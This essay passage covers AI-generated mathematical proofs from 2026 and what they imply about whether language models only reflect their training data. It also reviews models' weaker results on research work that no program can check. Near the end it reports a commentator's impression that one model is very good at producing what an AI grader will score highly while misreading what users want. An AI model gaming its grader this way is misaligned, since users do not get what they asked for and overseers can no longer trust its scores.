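In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, three of which it later withdrew. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. Many attempts must have failed, but that matters little when a program can check the proofs. If a model finds a proof once in 256 tries, the checker can discard the other 255, so a high pass@k is enough to produce a new theorem.

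A result from November gives a better idea of how new this work is. The discrete Fourier transform converts a list of N numbers, such as samples from a sound recording, into N frequencies:

Xₖ = Σ xⱼ e^(−2πijk/N)

The sum runs over all the samples xⱼ. Calculating every frequency separately takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, shares intermediate sums between frequencies and takes about N log N. For a million samples, that cuts the work from about a trillion operations to about 20 million.

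Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI's model proved a lower limit on the number of gates needed to compute the Fourier transform. The proof applies to exact linear circuits, in which each gate multiplies two available values by fixed weights and adds the results. For N samples, any such circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates. When N is a million, √(log N) is about 4.5 and log N is about 20, but the constants are unknown, so these figures can't be used to predict the speed of real programs. The model also designed circuits that come close to the limit, with a size that grows as N times a power of log N, where the power can be as close to one-half as desired. It is still not known whether any circuit can match N√(log N) up to a constant factor.

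A model might find a faster circuit by tinkering with published ones, but it couldn't find the lower bound that way, because the bound has to cover every possible circuit, including those nobody has thought of. The proof divides a circuit's paths from input to output into short and long ones. If the circuit were smaller than the bound allows, the short paths could only account for a table of weights that is mostly zeros, and the long paths could only add a correction built from a few combinations of the inputs. The proof shows that the weights of the Fourier transform can't be the sum of two such parts, so no circuit that small can compute it.

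Leslie Valiant proposed splitting circuits in much this way in 1977. In 2019, Zeev Dvir and Allen Liu showed that the Fourier transform doesn't resist the split as strongly as Valiant's argument required. So the model could have read about the general approach, and a good reason to doubt it would work here, but not about a version that did work. OpenAI also wrote the lower bound and the faster construction in Lean, a language in which software checks whether every step of a proof is valid, regardless of whether the proof sounds like a mathematician's.

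The most famous result of the year was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it in August, but had made progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists confirmed it the next day by checking about 17 million lines of Lean.

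According to Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and worked out what corresponded to that setting in the real problem. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument builds on Stepanov's older proof of a related result, but Claude had to find a substitute for a step that has no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Because a human expert picked the direction, this proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do by itself than results from a single prompt.

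Mathematicians' first impressions of novelty differ between proofs. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis used many things "that people had toyed with" but hadn't put together. At first glance, he thought the ideas in the full proof were completely different.

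A problem posed by Paul Erdős is harder for the reflection view to explain, because most published opinion about it was wrong. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians widely believed that a suitably scaled square grid was close to the best arrangement, which would mean that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. A model that could only return what mathematicians had written would have agreed that the grid was close to the best. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of another longstanding conjecture, which Alain Connes posed.

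These proofs use published definitions and methods, as mathematicians' own proofs do, so a defender of the reflection view could still call all of this recombination. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. If making such a connection is just recombination, then so is much of the best human mathematics, and the reflection view no longer identifies a limitation of language models.

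These theorems don't show how much of the ability came from rewards, because the models were also trained on an enormous amount of mathematics and had plenty of computing power for each attempt. The results are evidence against the claim that a language model's output is limited to what is in its corpus, but they don't settle what a model trained only on next-token prediction could do.

### Work that no program can check

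In most research, no program can check whether a question is worth asking or an idea is good. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on average in the October round.

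*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round with six models, none of which met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This is roughly the behavior the reflection view predicts, and it comes from some of the most capable publicly available models. The comparison with the theorems isn't exact, because those came largely from unreleased models. But relying on a first attempt makes sense for a system without a checker. When a proof fails, the model has a clear signal to try again, which it lacks when a research plan is mediocre but looks finished.

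Models also seem to be poor judges of what is new. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's assessment that, in a test of scientific work, Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited literature only shallowly connected to the problem.

An OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication uses, as an intermediate step, a lower bound on the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates. The bound grows faster than the length of the list, and researchers had sought such a result for general circuits since the early 1970s. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI didn't present the bound as a discovery, and two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. Rewarding a model for valid proofs teaches it to get each step right, but not to point out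 when a step is itself an important result.

Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch's results are consistent with that, though a score of about two-thirds on real work does show some generalization.

### Rewards and other people's intentions

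A proof is valid whatever its author wanted, so a model's proof of a new theorem is very little evidence about whether the model can work out what people want. The proof also doesn't address Bender and colleagues' claim that no communicative intent lies behind a model's text, or Vallor's moral objection to taking guidance from a record of the past.

Rewards could teach models more about people when there are correct answers to check predictions against. For example, a developer could reward a model for accurately predicting the weight of a town's recycling, which would train it to correct for errors in what residents say about how much they recycle. Only readers are available to judge interpretations of the ending of *Great Expectations*. A model trained on their ratings would learn which interpretations they find convincing, even though these can be wrong about what Dickens intended.

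Training on rewards may even make a model attend less to the person it is supposed to help. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly. This is one commentator's impression, but reward training could easily produce such a result, because a grader's standards are also a latent state, and a model can learn them very well without learning what the user meant.
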